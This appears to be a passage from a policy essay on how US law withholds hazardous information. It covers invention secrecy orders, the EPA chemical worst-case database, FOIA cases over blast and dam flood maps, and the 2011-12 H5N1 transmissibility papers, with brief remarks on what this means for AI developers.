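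Inventors cannot easily predict a secrecy order, because the list of technologies that prompt a review is classified. Nestor notes that a 1971 version, since released, included solar generators and inflatable boats.

Each order lasts a year, and to renew it the agency must decide again that the national interest requires it, except that orders continue automatically during a war or a declared emergency. The latest official count is 6,471 orders in force at the end of September 2024, a Patent Office figure published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. *Why Is the United States Government Hiding These Inventions?*, a newsletter post by arutzshevatuzarapost (2026), gives 6,543 for a year later and credits the same two organizations, but it is a much weaker source.

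The yearly review lifts few secrecy orders. In the year to September 2024 the office imposed 356 new orders, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40, or about 1 in 150 of those in force when the year began. In 2021 it lifted none. Some of this secrecy surely outlasts its purpose. For example, an application for a cipher device filed in 1936 became a patent only in 2000.

One type of secrecy order allows wide use of the invention and mainly prevents unlawful export, according to the Patent and Trademark Office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). This type accounted for 145 of the 356 new orders. Most orders go to government employees and contractors. Private inventors received 76 in the five years to 2024, and none in the final year.

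Nestor argues that some orders on private inventors may be unconstitutional prior restraints. The Supreme Court would not let the government suppress a classified history that its own officials had written, so it is hard to see why suppressing a private person's invention should be easier. She accepts that some inventions would meet the Pentagon Papers test and that the Act as a whole may be valid.

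It is hard to get a court to decide the question, and Nestor found essentially one case in which inventors properly raised the argument. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had devised a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force in 2014. The court dismissed their free-speech claim because the Air Force had already lifted its secrecy order. They settled for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. Suing while an order is in force is also hard, since the government can object that a trial would expose state secrets.

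### What this means for AI developers

Nestor mentions AI only in passing, as an example of what the government counts as a security threat, but the wording of the two statutes shows roughly what they cover. Restricted Data includes AI output on its subjects, because the definition does not require a human author. If a developer tests a model by asking it for weapon designs and one answer is correct, the saved answer could be Restricted Data even if nobody involved has ever seen a classified document. The category does not cover model weights, training methods or test results on other subjects.

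The Invention Secrecy Act applies only to inventions for which someone seeks a patent, so an AI company can avoid a secrecy order on a training method by keeping it as a trade secret. To stop a company from publishing its own research, the government would probably have to use another statute, such as export-control law, or persuade a judge under the Pentagon Papers test. Warren said he would have granted the injunction even without a statute, but he called the Atomic Energy Act the "most vital difference" between his case and the Pentagon Papers.

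Neither statute requires anyone to publish. A company that withholds technical details does not have to show any likelihood of harm, use the minimum restrictions or review its decision every year, and FOIA does not cover its internal files. Developers therefore write most of the rules for withholding information about AI themselves.

AI also weakens the case for suppressing compilations. Warren's reasoning relied on few people being able to pick out the relevant facts and connect them. If a public model can do that for anyone who asks, p₀ is higher and suppressing a single article achieves less. Restricting what the model will help with then makes more sense than suppressing the article.

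## Chemical accident scenarios: measuring what the internet would add

Judge Warren blocked the hydrogen bomb article without estimating how much it would add to the danger. Twenty years later, Congress ordered officials to assess how much releasing a database of hypothetical chemical accidents would increase the risk. It also ordered them to assess how the public would benefit from seeing the database, so that officials could compare the two.

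### Fifteen thousand worst cases

In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 3,000 people. Congress responded with several laws, including a 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act that required plants holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals to file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). About 15,000 plants filed one.

Each plan covers the plant's accident history and safety measures, and includes an "off-site consequence analysis" of what a release would do to people outside the plant. For the worst case, the plant assumes it releases the largest amount of a chemical held in any single vessel or pipe. It then calculates the "distance to endpoint", the farthest distance at which the release would still do serious harm, estimates how many people live within that distance, and lists the schools, hospitals and parks there. A second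 scenario describes a more likely accident. Neither scenario includes the probability of the accident.

The EPA planned to post everything in the plans online because the rule depended partly on public scrutiny. According to the agency's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure of Off-Site Consequence Analysis* (2000), it chose not to impose new requirements for specific safety measures and relied on that scrutiny to help make plants reduce their risks.

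FBI officials (1999) testified that they first heard of this plan at an EPA meeting in December 1997. They feared that anyone in the world could search the database for a target without leaving a trace. In November 1998 the EPA dropped its plan to post the worst cases and adopted an FBI suggestion to let state and local agencies and libraries see them over a secure computer system, the Los Angeles Times reported in *EPA Won’t Post Chemical Casualty Data on Internet*. But then-recent amendments to FOIA might still have allowed a requester to obtain the whole database in electronic form and post it.

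A 1997 study stated that posting the plans would raise any existing threat of attack "by a factor of seven". The Aegis Research Corporation repeated this figure in a 1998 report for the Chemical Manufacturers Association, according to the trade newsletter Daily Environment Report (1998). Aegis did not estimate the existing threat, so nobody could use the factor to calculate an absolute risk.

In August 1999 Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which exempted the consequence analyses from FOIA for at least a year. During that time, the President had the Justice Department assess the increased risk of crime from posting the analyses, and the EPA assess the incentive that disclosure would give plants to prevent accidents. He then had to issue a rule that minimised accidents, the added risk of crime and harm to public health.

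### What the Justice Department estimated

The department did not estimate a probability. Its argument, as EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), the proposed rule of April, summarised it, went like this:

1. Terrorists increasingly wanted mass casualties, but chemical and other weapons of mass destruction are hard to make or obtain.
2. Breaking open a tank at an existing plant may look easier. Foreign armies and terrorist groups had done it, and in the previous two years American police had stopped two plots to do it.
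3. The database would help an attacker choose among 15,000 plants.
4. Nothing already public was as complete or as easy to use.

The Department of Justice (2000) concluded from this that posting the data online would increase the risk by offering "one-stop shopping" for targets. It sorted the data by how much they would help an attacker, and gave no number for the increase in risk.

| Data | Examples | Department's judgement |
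|---|---|---|
| Consequences of a release | Distance to endpoint, number of residents, nearby schools, maps | Greatest risk |
| How the release happens | Chemical, quantity, release rate, cause | Smaller but appreciable risk |
| Safety equipment | Dikes and other systems that limit a release | Least likely to be exploited, or already easy to find |

One commenter objected that the Department of Justice had shown only that the data would help a terrorist, not that they would increase the risk. In their final rule of August 2000, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, the department and EPA replied that the data were helpful and not otherwise available, so posting them had to increase the risk. This shows that the increase is above zero, at least if some attacker would use the data, but not how large it is.

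The ranking suggests that the main danger was a more harmful attack, not a more likely one. Someone who reads that 40,000 people live near a plant learns nothing about how to get in, but can choose that plant over one in a desert. In the opening section's comparison, this raises H, the size of the harm, more than it raises p₁.

How much it raises H depends on how well attackers can already choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on any of the 100 worst plants would kill 5,000 people and an attack on any other would kill 10. An attacker who picked at random from all 15,000 plants would kill 43 people on average, so a list of the worst plants would make the attack more than 100 times as deadly. But attackers don't pick at random. If one with a road map and some common sense would hit one of the worst 100 half the time, the average without the list is already about 2,500 deaths,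 and the list only doubles it.

### What attackers could find elsewhere

So the department's case rested heavily on its account of the other ways to get the information. The executive summaries of plants' plans were already online, but some contained all the consequence data and others almost none, and nobody could search or sort them. Local emergency committees held lists of chemicals, but people had to ask for them in person or by post, and the department thought criminals would avoid that contact. Some organisations had published their own worst-case databases, using less accurate data. Anyone could also calculate the distances from public information, though the department said this would take "significant effort and know-how".

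The EPA, by contrast, found that motivated and skilled people could estimate the same consequences "with relative ease", but that the general public was unlikely to try. If so, withholding the data hinders a curious neighbour more than a serious attacker, who would be motivated to do the work. The department's best reply is that many would-be attackers are not very skilled, and that an easy anonymous search might tempt some of them.

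The two plots mentioned in the proposed rule, both stopped by the police, do not help much here. According to commenters, the criminals in the American cases had personal knowledge of the plants they targeted, and people like that do not need a database to find a target. The agencies answered that the cases proved only that criminals in the United States had considered such attacks. That is fair, but two cases from a period with no database can't show whether outsiders would use one.

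### The benefits the EPA found

The EPA began with past accidents. Between mid-1994 and mid-1999, the plants reported about 1,900 serious accidents, which killed 33 people, injured 8,300 and forced 221,000 to evacuate or take shelter. The accidents caused more than a billion dollars in direct damage, and lost business cost another two to four times that amount.

The EPA cited the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of factory emissions, as evidence that publicity reduces such harm. Reported emissions had fallen 43 per cent since 1988 while industrial production rose 28 per cent, and factories that the press had named as the worst polluters cut their emissions more than others. Industry commenters attributed the fall to economics and other regulations, and pointed out that the inventory records actual emissions, while the accident scenarios are hypothetical. The comparison between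 factories is stronger evidence than the overall fall, because the EPA found the same pattern among small emitters that got bad press. Still, publicity may work less well on accidents, because a factory can report lower emissions each year but has nothing comparable to report when an accident doesn't happen.

The EPA's evidence on access is more convincing. About 3,200 local emergency committees held chemical data on some 560,000 sites, and together they received about 3,500 requests a year, roughly one per committee. Scorecard, a website that ranked polluters, had more than half a million page views a month. People use data when they can find them at home and someone has already interpreted them.

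### Weighing two unknowns

Neither agency quantified its side of the comparison. Commenters called this a fundamental flaw, and the agencies replied that they had no clear basis for estimating the probability of an accident or of an attack. The programme was only a year old, and the consequence data had not been public, so nobody could observe the effect of releasing them. The agencies could not estimate how many deaths any form of access would prevent or cause.

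They nevertheless decided against full posting because a deliberate release would probably do far more damage than an accidental one, and because the added risk would begin at once, while plants would take time to become safer. The first reason leaves out how often each kind of release happens. Chemical accidents happened about once a day, and nobody had yet carried out a successful attack on an American plant. Five years later, *Chemical Facility Security* (Schierow, 2005), a report for Congress, still rated the near-term risk of death and injury from attacks as low relative to the likelihood of accidents.

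A rough calculation was possible without these probabilities. Suppose that posting would have prevented a tenth of the accidents, and that an attack would kill 1,000 people. The accidents killed 6.6 people a year, so posting would have saved 0.66 lives a year. It would have caused more deaths than it prevented only if it raised the yearly chance of an attack somewhere in the country by more than about 1 in 1,500. Counting injuries and damage would raise that threshold, and a deadlier attack would lower it. The calculation doesn't settle whether to post, but the department could have used it to see what it needed to argue about.

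Both agencies also accepted that disclosure can reduce the harm from attacks, because neighbours who know about a danger can prepare for a release whatever its cause. A plant that shrinks its chlorine tank after public pressure is also a less attractive target. The department considered this benefit separately from its finding that posting would increase the risk, although a full estimate of the added risk would have subtracted the benefit.

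### Ten plants a month

The rule that the agencies issued in August 2000 divided the data among several forms of access.

The EPA would post online the safety equipment that each plant had assumed in its scenarios, along with technical details such as wind speed, the chemical's concentration and the terrain. It would leave out the chemical's name, the quantity and cause of the release, the distance, the number of residents and any map. The safety equipment was on the department's list of data that could help an attacker, but here the agencies did compare the added risk with what was already public. They judged that posting it would add little because nearly identical information was online elsewhere in the plans. They withheld the chemical's name because of the mosaic argument that readers could combine it with other items to work out more sensitive ones.

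For the rest, people would have to visit one of at least 50 federal reading rooms. A visitor shows government photo identification, signs a sheet that the staff keep for three years, and may then read the paper analyses for up to ten plants a month, located anywhere in the country. The agencies chose ten because 82 per cent of the counties with such plants had ten or fewer. The limit does not apply to plants in the visitor's own emergency planning district, or to plants elsewhere whose worst-case accident could reach it. Visitors may take handwritten notes but may not make photocopies.

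Anyone could also submit an address and learn whether a plant's worst-case accident might affect it, though not which plant. Local officials could tell residents what the analyses contained, as long as they did not hand out the forms or the database, but many would not. The EPA found that the law's criminal penalties, which reached a million dollars, had a "chilling effect" even though they applied only to wilful violations. Companies could publish their own analyses, and about 1,000 had told the EPA they had done so.

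The rule restricts comparison between plants more than access to the facts about any one of them. An attacker who already has ten plants in mind can show identification and read about all ten in an afternoon. Copying the records of all 15,000 at ten a month would take 125 people visiting every month for a year. This fits the department's theory that the main danger lay in helping an attacker choose a target. But the EPA thought the public also needed to compare plants, since a neighbour can judge a plant's tank only by knowing what similar plants store. The EPA's figures on paper records suggest that few people would make the trip.

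### Access since 2000

Public access to the unrestricted parts of the plans changed more often than access to the restricted parts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the EPA took the unrestricted parts off its website, although the 1999 law did not require this. In 2004 it stopped requiring plants to describe the consequence analysis in their executive summaries, which removed one of the alternative sources the Justice Department had discussed. In 2024 the agency put the unrestricted data back online in a searchable tool and gave people within six miles of a plant the right to request safety information from the plant. The EPA took the tool down in 2025.

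In February 2026 the EPA proposed changing the accident rules again, in a proposal titled "Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention". The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network of researchers that tracks federal environmental data, cited the Justice Department's assessment in its comment on the proposal (EDGI 2026). Congress had ordered the assessment to inform a decision due within a year, and people were still citing it in arguments 26 years later.

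### RAND counts the substitutes

After 2001 agencies also removed many maps from their websites, and two federal mapping agencies asked RAND to work out which ones had been worth removing. *Mapping the Risks* (Baker et al., 2004) measured how much of the information was available elsewhere, which the Justice Department had not done for chemicals. About 6 per cent of the 629 federal data sets looked useful to an attacker. Checking for substitutes reduced that to the handful mentioned in the opening section, and none of the 629 was essential to an attack.

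So an official who checked only for usefulness would have withheld nearly 40 data sets. For RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), researchers searched more than 2,000 web pages for substitutes and found over 300 non-federal sources of similar information, including companies, universities and foreign bodies.

Sean Moulton, who wrote about the study for an open-government group, drew a stronger conclusion. His *Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security* (2004) called the removals unnecessary and unproductive. The figures show that wholesale removal takes down mostly harmless maps, but a few of the removals may still have made sense.

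The Federal Geographic Data Committee turned this approach into its 2005 guidelines. Their three questions, about usefulness, uniqueness and benefit, are part of a longer procedure:

1. If another organisation produced the data, follow that organisation's instructions.
2. Ask the three questions in order, and publish as soon as one answer is no.
3. If all three answers are yes, change the data to remove the sensitive part, provided the agency has the authority to do so.
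4. If that would not be enough, restrict access, again only with legal authority.

This order saves effort because an agency has to weigh benefits, the hardest step, only for the few data sets that are both useful and unique.

The procedure gives no clear answer for the chemical database. The database easily passes the usefulness test. Whether it is unique depends on what an official compares it with, since a skilled person could estimate the distance for any single plant, but nobody else had a reliable list of all 15,000. If the official decides that the full list is what counts, the decision depends on the benefit step, where the EPA had evidence that disclosure would help but no figure for how much. Maps of the land that a failed dam would flood raise the same difficulty.

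Officials often lack the knowledge of attackers that the procedure requires. To decide whether data would be useful to an attacker, an official has to imagine a particular person with a particular plan, and almost any map is useful to someone clever and patient enough. It would help to know how past attackers chose their targets and what they failed to find out, but successful attacks are rare, and police often keep the details of failed ones secret.

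The other is a list of substitutes. RAND had a research team and a sponsor, while an official reviewing one map on a deadline may run a few searches and conclude that nothing similar exists. The list also goes out of date. Google Earth appeared in 2005, a year after the study, and soon anyone could view aerial images of most industrial sites for free. A data set that was unique in 2004 may have had a dozen substitutes by 2010, but the restriction on it remains unless someone checks again.

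## Explosives maps and dam flood maps in court

An agency that overestimates how much a map would help an attacker can withhold it for years without anyone checking its reasoning, unless the requester sues under FOIA. Three such lawsuits concerned maps of areas that an explosion or flood would reach.

### Blast distances at a naval magazine

The US Navy stores weapons and ammunition on Indian Island in Puget Sound, Washington. It calculates how far apart explosives must be to prevent a chain reaction, and draws maps of how far hypothetical blasts would reach. Glen Milner, who lived in the area, asked for this information in 2003 and 2004. He wanted to know whether an explosion would endanger him and his neighbours, according to Public Citizen. The Navy withheld 81 of about 1,000 files, Courthouse News reported, although Milner had already bought a section of the Navy's operations manual online.

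The Navy relied on FOIA's Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". Some courts had applied the exemption to more than personnel rules. In 1981 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, let an agency withhold a manual on surveillance techniques. The court reasoned that Congress could not have wanted FOIA to undermine law enforcement, so it read Exemption 2 as covering any "predominantly internal" record whose disclosure would significantly risk "circumvention" of the law, meaning it would help people break or evade the law. Lawyers called this reading "High 2" and used "Low 2" for records about matters such as parking and sick leave. Three other appeals courts adopted High 2, and one of them, the Ninth Circuit, ruled for the Navy because the maps would show a terrorist the best targets.

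The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that ruling by eight votes to one in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "personnel" means human resources, so a personnel file is a file about an employee, not any file an employee uses. She added that in 1986 Congress had put a circumvention test into Exemption 7(E), which protects law enforcement techniques and guidelines, and that this would have been pointless if Exemption 2 already contained one. High 2 had also encouraged agencies to overuse Exemption 2. The Forest Service had cited it to withhold the locations of birds' nests, and in 2009 federal departments cited it more than 72,000 times.

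Kagan accepted the Navy's statement that releasing the maps would put its ability to store munitions safely at significant risk. But she thought that Congress had already balanced openness against security, and that judges may not redo that balance case by case. The Navy could still classify the maps, even after receiving the request, or ask Congress for a new law. It could also argue that the maps fell under Exemption 7(F), which protects some law enforcement records. The lower courts had not considered that exemption.

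Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, thought these alternatives would leave gaps. Computer passwords, safe combinations and building plans may have nothing to do with law enforcement, and classifying a building plan makes it harder to share with the local fire brigade. Congress had created UCNI partly to solve the same problem. Breyer's worry was reasonable, but it supported passing a new statute, and Congress passed one for the Defense Department before the end of the year.

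### Danger to "any individual"

Exemption 7(F) covers records compiled "for law enforcement purposes" whose release "could reasonably be expected to endanger the life or physical safety of any individual". Until 1986 it protected only law enforcement personnel, and the agency had to show that release "would" endanger them. Congress loosened both restrictions, mainly to protect witnesses, informants and their families.

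Unlike the UCNI test, this wording does not require a *significant* increase in danger, but it covers only danger to people. The first condition excludes less than it seems to. In a separate opinion in *Milner*, Justice Samuel Alito argued that law enforcement includes preventing crime, and that a building plan qualifies if officials later give it to the police for security purposes. The phrase is still in dispute, and in April 2026 Art, Topic and colleagues, in *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*, urged the Supreme Court to hear a case about it.

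### Flood maps of four dams

Eight days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Living Rivers, an environmental group in Utah, asked the Bureau of Reclamation for flood maps. The Bureau runs Hoover Dam and Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River, and the maps show the flooding downstream if either dam failed, including when the water would arrive and, in most cases, how deep it would be. The Bureau refused, at first under Exemption 2. Eight years before *Milner*, Campbell (2003) rejected that argument in *Living Rivers, Inc. v. US Bureau of Reclamation* because the maps had nothing to do with personnel practices, but she accepted the Bureau's new argument under Exemption 7(F).

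The only evidence was a written declaration by Larry Todd, the Bureau's director of security. He stated that the public could not readily find the information elsewhere, that terrorists could use the maps to compare the damage from attacking different dams, and that the arrival times could help them cut off evacuation routes. Campbell said she gave the declaration "no special deference", but Living Rivers had filed no evidence to contradict it.

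The group had a good argument about added risk. It was willing to give up the arrival times and depths, and contended that a map of the flooded area alone would not make an attack easier or more likely. Anyone with a contour map can see roughly which towns lie below a dam, so an attacker would probably learn much less from the outline than from the times. Living Rivers suggested that the judge look at the maps in private and separate the flooded areas from the times and depths. The judge concluded from Todd's declaration that the Bureau had already considered what to release, and let it withhold everything.

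The ruling carried little weight as a precedent because nobody appealed it, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Appeals Court Radically Expands FOIA Safety Exemption*. The D.C. Circuit's 2014 ruling mattered much more. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a non-profit group, believed that the US section of the International Boundary and Water Commission was managing two dams on the Rio Grande badly, and asked for its records. The Commission released many of them but withheld the flood maps for the Amistad and Falcon dams. *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. United States Section* (Kavanaugh, 2014) upheld that decision. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, adopted Alito's broad view of law enforcement and ruled that the maps could be withheld because they help police keep order in an emergency and help prevent attacks.

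As evidence of the danger, the Commission offered a declaration much like Todd's and an intelligence alert that drug traffickers had allegedly plotted to blow up Falcon Dam and had warned some local residents to leave. Kavanaugh thought that this confirmed common sense. The alert does show that the chance of an attack without disclosure, p₀, was above zero. But it is weak evidence of how much the maps would add to the danger. If the traffickers were already warning people to leave, they had some idea of who would be flooded.

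Kavanaugh did not think such evidence necessary in every case. An agency only has to show that it "reasonably estimated that sensitive information could be misused for nefarious ends", and courts generally defer to the executive branch's predictions about national security. This is close to a test of whether the information would be useful to an attacker. The agency does not have to show that the attacker couldn't find it elsewhere, or that the map would change what anyone does. Kavanaugh expected agencies would ordinarily be able to withhold blueprints, maps and emergency plans for critical infrastructure, so for these records the ruling restored much of the power to withhold that agencies had lost with the end of High 2.

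Paula Dinerstein, who argued the case for Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), said in the group's press release that an agency could now withhold "even phonebooks" if an official could imagine a bad use for them. She exaggerated, since an ordinary phone book is not a law enforcement record, but she was right that the court had set no clear limit.

### Adding up tiny risks

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, had tried to set a limit in 2008. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted 21 photographs of American soldiers abusing detainees in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Defense Department argued that releasing them would provoke attacks on troops, allied forces and civilians there. Gleeson (2008), in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Department of Defense*, assumed that this was true and still ordered their release. He held that an agency must identify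 at least one endangered person "with reasonable specificity" and may not add up tiny risks across a vast population until harm to someone becomes likely.

This is the wrong way to measure harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing the photographs would add a 1 in 5 million chance of death for each of 50 million people. No individual could reasonably expect to die, but the release would cause ten deaths on average, and those count as much as ten deaths in one village.

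Gleeson's better reason for his limit was that an expert could say in good faith that almost any inflammatory document might get someone killed somewhere. That would be easier to say the worse the misconduct in the document was. The government could already use the classification system for diffuse threats to national security, and that system bans classifying information to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment. Gleeson did not want Exemption 7(F) to become a second system without such safeguards. He also agreed with the government that once the exemption applies, judges may not weigh the danger against the public interest.

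The limit lost its binding force in 2009, when Congress let the Defense Department withhold such photographs and the Supreme Court set Gleeson's ruling aside. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. United States Department of Defense* (2018), the Second Circuit upheld the department's refusal to release more of them under the new law.

Flood maps are particularly easy to withhold even under Gleeson's narrower test, because the map itself shows who is in danger. He wrote that the people below the dams in *Living Rivers* were a specific, identifiable group, and Kavanaugh relied on this to say that the Commission would have won under either reading.

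### What Congress changed

Congress had often dealt with security records one industry at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Security-Related Information* (2006) describes laws on aviation, ports and drinking water that exempt such records from FOIA. On 31 December 2011, less than ten months after *Milner*, Congress did the same for military infrastructure.

The new law, section 130e of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets the Secretary of Defense withhold unclassified information that would reveal vulnerabilities in the department's critical infrastructure if exploiting them "would likely" cause significant damage or disruption to the department. The definition explicitly includes explosives safety information, including storage and handling, so it covers records like those Milner wanted. "Likely" applies to the damage or disruption, so the Secretary does not have to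 find that anyone is likely to exploit the vulnerabilities. Harm to the neighbours is not part of the definition.

Unlike Exemption 7(F), section 130e requires the Secretary to consider the public interest. The Secretary must determine in writing that the public interest in disclosure "does not outweigh" the case for secrecy, so the information stays secret if the two are equal. The Secretary must also give the reasons to anyone who asks. Section 130e is not in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026), a July list of laws that courts have accepted as grounds for withholding, so judges have done little to define its limits.

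The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses most non-federal hydropower dams, has its own rule protecting "critical energy infrastructure information". The Code of Federal Regulations defines this as specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information that could be useful to someone planning an attack and that FOIA already exempts. Information that only gives a facility's general location does not count. In 2015 Congress created a separate FOIA exemption for designated information about critical electric infrastructure. Designations last up to five years, and officials can renew them.

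The energy rule sets a low threshold, but it also provides managed access, giving sensitive material only to vetted applicants under conditions. Applicants must prove their identity, explain why they need the information and sign a non-disclosure agreement. An official then weighs their need for the information against its sensitivity.

Under the 2016 foreseeable-harm requirement, an agency can use most FOIA exemptions only if it foresees that disclosure "would harm" the protected interest. In a 2021 case about the FBI's internal deliberations, the D.C. Circuit required a focused and concrete explanation of the harm and rejected general statements about what disclosure might do.

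This requirement could help someone who wants a flood map, because "would harm" is stricter than Kavanaugh's "could be misused". But a judge might decide that it adds nothing to Exemption 7(F), which already requires expected danger. The requirement also does not apply to information that another statute exempts, including anything covered by section 130e or the 2015 energy law.

Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and judges sometimes enforce this even when they accept the exemption. *Tax Analysts v. IRS*, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview* dates to 14 October 2026, concerned "data cards" that the tax agency's AI models use to choose which complex partnerships to audit. According to FOIA Advisor, the judge agreed that Exemption 7(E) protected the cards. But the agency had not explained what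 they looked like, how many pages there were or how much of the material was exempt, so he could not tell whether it had withheld too much. A judge who asked those questions about the Colorado River maps would have had to consider whether to treat flood outlines differently from arrival times.

### The British test

Several exemptions in Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 apply when disclosure "would, or would be likely to, prejudice" an interest such as the prevention of crime. In *John Connor Press Associates v Information Commissioner* (2006), the Information Tribunal, which heard appeals under the Act, took "likely" to require a real and significant risk. The chance can be lower than 50 per cent, but a remote or hypothetical possibility is not enough.

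For these exemptions, an authority that finds such a risk must still apply a public interest test, and may withhold the information only if the public interest in keeping the exemption outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the two are equal, it must disclose the information, whereas section 130e allows withholding in a tie.

### A map for the people downstream

Whether the residents of a town below a dam can get its flood map, including arrival times and depths, depends on which rule applies.

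| Rule | What the agency must show | Does the residents' need count? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption 2 since *Milner* | The map concerns personnel matters | No | This exemption fails |
| Exemption 7(F), Kavanaugh | Someone could misuse the map to endanger life | No | Withhold all of it |
| Exemption 7(F), Gleeson | Release could endanger people it can identify | No, once the exemption applies | Withhold |
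| Section 130e | The map reveals a serious vulnerability in a military dam | Yes, but a tie means secrecy | Uncertain |
| Energy rule | The map has design details useful to an attacker | Yes, for each applicant | Residents may see it if they promise secrecy |
| British test | A real and significant risk | Yes, and a tie means release | Release at least the outline |

Section 130e might not cover the map, because a flood map shows what happens after a dam breaks, not how to break it. In Britain, the request would technically fall under separate regulations on environmental information, which add a presumption in favour of disclosure. Residents of an English town might not need to ask, because the Environment Agency already publishes maps of the areas that large reservoirs could flood.

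The residents' need can be large compared with the added risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing by accident each year, and that a failure would kill 1,000 people, or 900 if the map had shown them which way to go. Publishing the map would save 0.01 lives a year on average. If an attack would also kill 1,000 people, publishing would cause more deaths than it prevented only if it raised the yearly chance of a successful attack by more than 1 in 100,000. If that chance is 1 in a million without the map, publishing would have to make a successful attack more than 11 times as likely. A judge applying Exemption 7(F) cannot make this comparison, even though the people whose safety justifies withholding the map are the ones asking for it.

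It is harder to decide whether to publish the flood's arrival times than the outline of the flooded area. An attacker could use the times to choose which bridge to block, but a family needs them to know whether it has time to drive out or should climb the nearest hill. Publishing evacuation routes instead would help the family, but the routes would also show the attacker which bridges matter.

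## Biology papers: the bird flu experiments and AI-designed proteins

The people who need a dam's flood map live below the dam and can all ask the same government for it, but a laboratory result about an infectious disease may matter to doctors in a hundred countries, most of whom have no dealings with the government that wants to withhold it. American officials ran into this problem in 2011, over two papers on bird flu.

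H5N1 is a bird flu virus that occasionally infects people. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had each produced H5N1 viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Both had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

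### What the board first advised

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members thought the experiments had answered the important question of whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals. They also thought the details would let other people make such a virus. In December 2011 they advised publishing the conclusions without the details that someone could misuse.

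This plan assumed that the benefit and the danger lay in different parts of each paper. Health ministries would learn that H5N1 could cause a pandemic without anyone learning how to start one. But laboratories that test samples from sick birds and people wanted to know which changes in the virus to watch for, so the passages the board wanted to remove were the most useful ones to them.

The members explained their unanimous recommendation in a January 2012 statement, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Appendix B* (2013) reprints. Like Judge Warren in the hydrogen bomb case, they relied mainly on the size of the possible harm and did not estimate how likely anyone was to cause it.

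### No lawful way to share the details

The board could only advise, so the decision was up to the authors and the journals. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his response would depend on whether the government produced a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. Officials tried to write one but could not finish in time.

Classification was the obvious legal tool. National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985, makes classification the way to control the results of federally funded basic research at universities and laboratories when national security requires it. Agencies may not otherwise restrict the reporting of such research unless a statute lets them. The directive protects researchers from vague, half-secret restrictions, since an official must either classify the work and accept the limits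 that come with classification, or let the researcher publish.

Neither choice suited the flu papers. Officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, and it was doubtful that results held in Rotterdam qualified. The classification order also forbids classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. Classification would have limited the papers to people with American security clearances, excluding the laboratories in Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam that were dealing with human cases.

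Voluntary redaction avoided these problems, but someone then had to keep the removed passages and distribute them. If NIH kept them, anyone could request them under FOIA, and after the *Milner* ruling that March, NIH could not have used Exemption 2 to refuse.

CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, reported in *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* that American and Dutch rules on exporting sensitive information were another obstacle. Export rules generally exempt research results that scientists publish openly, but details cut from a paper may lose that exemption. A researcher could therefore need a licence to send a laboratory in Jakarta details that they could have published without one.

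The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in Geneva in February 2012, attended mostly by flu researchers and public health officials. The participants accepted that a system for restricted sharing might be useful one day, but doubted that anyone could build one quickly across so many national laws. They considered redaction unworkable without such a system, and preferred to delay both papers and then publish them in full. Flu researchers stood to gain from publication and had less reason than a security agency to focus on misuse, but they were right about the practical problem, because the board had proposed withholding part of each paper when no system existed for sharing that part.

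### Twelve votes to six

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts, and NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. Its members questioned the authors, heard from editors and flu experts, and received a classified briefing. They said they favoured unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose "a significant and near-term risk" to public health and safety, or the risk was too great for any benefit to justify.

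The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The majority concluded that the altered viruses in the Fouchier manuscript did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the paper would not help anyone cause harm soon. The minority read it as describing viruses with both properties. This disagreement was unusual for a withholding decision because it was about the content of the paper, which the author was there to explain, rather than the intentions of unknown attackers.

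They also disagreed about the benefit of publishing. The majority thought the details would improve monitoring of the virus and the choice of vaccine strains, and feared that other countries would resent the United States for holding back health information. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, so monitoring for the laboratory changes could distract from the ones that mattered. They added that existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread.

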